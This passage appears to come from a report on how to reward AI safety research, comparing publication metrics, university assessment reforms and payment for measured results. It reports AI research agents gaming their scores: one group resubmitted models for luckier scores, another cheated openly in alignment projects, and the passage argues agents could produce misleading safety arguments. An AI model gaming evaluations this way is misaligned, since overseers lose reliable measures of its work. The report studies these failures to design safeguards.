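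Some of the difficulty may be specific to the test. Several models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. With so few pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

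*InsightPro* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 domains on six qualities, including novelty and importance. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. The ideas came from six systems, so they may have varied more in quality than the safety proposals did, and large differences are easier to see. The model matched the experts on every quality except soundness, which was also the one the experts agreed on least. Soundness is the closest of the six to rigor, which is what a funder most needs to judge, so delegating that judgment to the model would be especially risky.

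Models do much better when someone has already chosen the problem and how to score it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing.

### Paying for a measured result

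A funder can pay for progress on a safety problem, rather than for papers, if there is a good way to measure that progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to give harmful answers), and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways of retraining small open models to reduce each failure.

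Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The score was the percentage of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for one type of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured), 82 percent for deception and 26 percent for sycophancy. They also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

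Twenty-eight researchers experienced in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents brought a model to 97 percent of the improvement that correct training labels would have given it, for about $18,000.

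A payment for a measured result becomes another publication count if someone can raise the measure without achieving the goal. Chen and colleagues took several precautions against this:

- The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean, so covering 90 percent of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third earned 0, where an ordinary average would have given 60 percent.
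- A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions.
- Before each experiment, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then locked the text so that the agent could not adjust its explanation to fit the result, much as in a registered report.
- Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The precautions mattered. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those they resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the study's best reported methods came from cheating, but people with a salary at stake might try harder to hide cheating.

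The models' ability to follow instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The methods still qualified because the test meant to catch such side effects was too small to distinguish these drops from chance. As Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, the decline appeared where the measurement was least precise. A funder that pays for safety scores should therefore measure possible side effects at least as precisely as the improvement it wants.

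Choosing the wrong measure is also easy. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents worked on alignment problems. The scores often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to raise them. Each project produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. Publishing all the records is therefore not enough if nobody can check them in a reasonable time.

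Many safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, have no adequate measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents working on such questions could produce catastrophically misleading arguments for a system's safety even without trying to sabotage the work. A funder that paid only for measurable progress would move researchers away from these questions. It would do better to pay for scores where several independent tests exist and keep a separate budget for other questions.

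### What universities adopted instead of counts

Two international agreements call for institutions to rely less on publication metrics. The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) opposes judging an article by the journal it appears in. The 2022 Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, whose signatories work together as the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), calls for institutions to rely mainly on expert judgment and to recognize contributions such as peer review, teamwork and data sharing. Neither agreement has a budget for rewarding research, so their effect depends on what the signatories do.

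Aalborg University in Denmark had signed DORA, but after the national indicator ended, its board asked for a quantitative replacement to use in budgets from 2024 (Bjerg Bennike and Melchiorsen, 2022, *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University*). *The AAU Research and Innovation Indicator* (Stoustrup, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a design with two parts. Publication points, adjusted for citations, determine 70 percent of the money. The other 30 percent depends on collaboration, visibility, openness and, since a 2025 revision, innovation. To receive this share, a department needs an agreement with its dean, who assesses its plans instead of applying a formula.

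The university replaced the journal levels in its points system with a comparison of each department's citations to the world average for its fields. The adjustment affects only the share of a department's work that the Scopus database covers. In a simplified version, a department with 100 points, 80 percent coverage and citations 50 percent above average would get 80 × 1.5 + 20 = 140 points. A humanities department also with 100 points and the same citation rate, but 10 percent coverage, would get 105. The citation rate comes from earlier years because new papers have not had time to be cited.

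Aalborg's scheme follows DORA's advice about journals, but it mostly replaces journal prestige with citation impact, and rigor counts only if a dean considers it. The flawed safety benchmark with five times the average number of citations would raise its department's income, and the student's paper that exposed it would lower the department's citation rate.

Aalborg kept a publication count because it believed the Danish indicator had worked. It had applied the indicator more intensively than any other university, down to individuals. Stoustrup and colleagues report that it was the only Danish university to increase its articles, level 2 publications and citations. Between 2015 and 2019, the level 2 share of its points rose from 42 to 54 percent. This is some evidence that strong local incentives need not reduce citation impact. However, Aalborg started with the lowest share of the eight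 universities and had the most room to improve. Copenhagen Business School's share rose almost as much, from 65 to 75 percent. An earlier study that praised Aalborg's results also warned that such figures vary too much to be used on individuals.

American universities have concentrated on promotion rules. The National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026) summarizes a 2025 workshop at which Laurie Leshin, a former president of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, described one reform. The institute began to recognize research on teaching, practical applications and work with communities alongside basic research. In the three years after the change, it promoted three times as many faculty members, and six times as many women, as in the three years before.

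These figures show that the rules affected careers, although other changes at the institute may have contributed. They do not measure the quality of the research. The new rules also require work to be public, open to criticism and shareable with other scholars. A confidential evaluation of an AI system would fail the first requirement however useful it was, so broader criteria do not automatically help safety researchers.

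### Matching schemes to kinds of safety work

Different safety work goes wrong in different ways, so no single scheme suits all of it.

| Kind of work | Most suitable reward | Confidence in the match |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that inform a release decision | Payment for an approved plan, whatever the result, with audits | Moderate |
| Benchmarks and results that many developers rely on | Payment for verification | Moderate |
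| Known failures with several good measures | Payment for measured improvement, with hidden tests | Fairly high for small models, lower for deployed systems |
| Theory and speculative research | Long grants, with a lottery among proposals of similar merit | Moderate for the grants, low for the lottery |
| Confidential assessments inside companies | A fixed fee, and a second evaluator with the same access | Low |
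| Choosing people early in their careers | A panel that reads two works | Low to moderate |

The case for approved plans in release tests rests on evidence from psychology and a clear mechanism, but AI developers can train models on a published protocol in a way that volunteers in psychology studies cannot. The case for verification rests mainly on arithmetic and is strongest where many people use the same result, because one audit then protects all of them.

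Long grants suit speculative work because a wrong idea does little harm and a good one may take years. HHMI's results support this, but its scientists had already proved themselves, and many people entering AI safety have not. A funder could give newcomers a one-year grant, then carefully read two of their works to get some evidence before committing for longer.

Confidential assessments are the hardest to match with a reward scheme, because the usual safeguards depend on outsiders reading the work. A fixed fee removes the incentive to produce publishable findings, but the evaluator may still soften her conclusions to keep her access. The fee should therefore come from a funder other than the company, and before the company sees any conclusions, it should commit to giving her access for a set period.

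The table leaves out weighted counts because they are meant for funders with too many papers to read, and safety funders have few enough to read. A ministry that divides money among universities with thousands of researchers cannot read all their papers. The Alignment Project made about 60 awards in its first round, so reading two works by each recipient would have meant reading about 120 documents.
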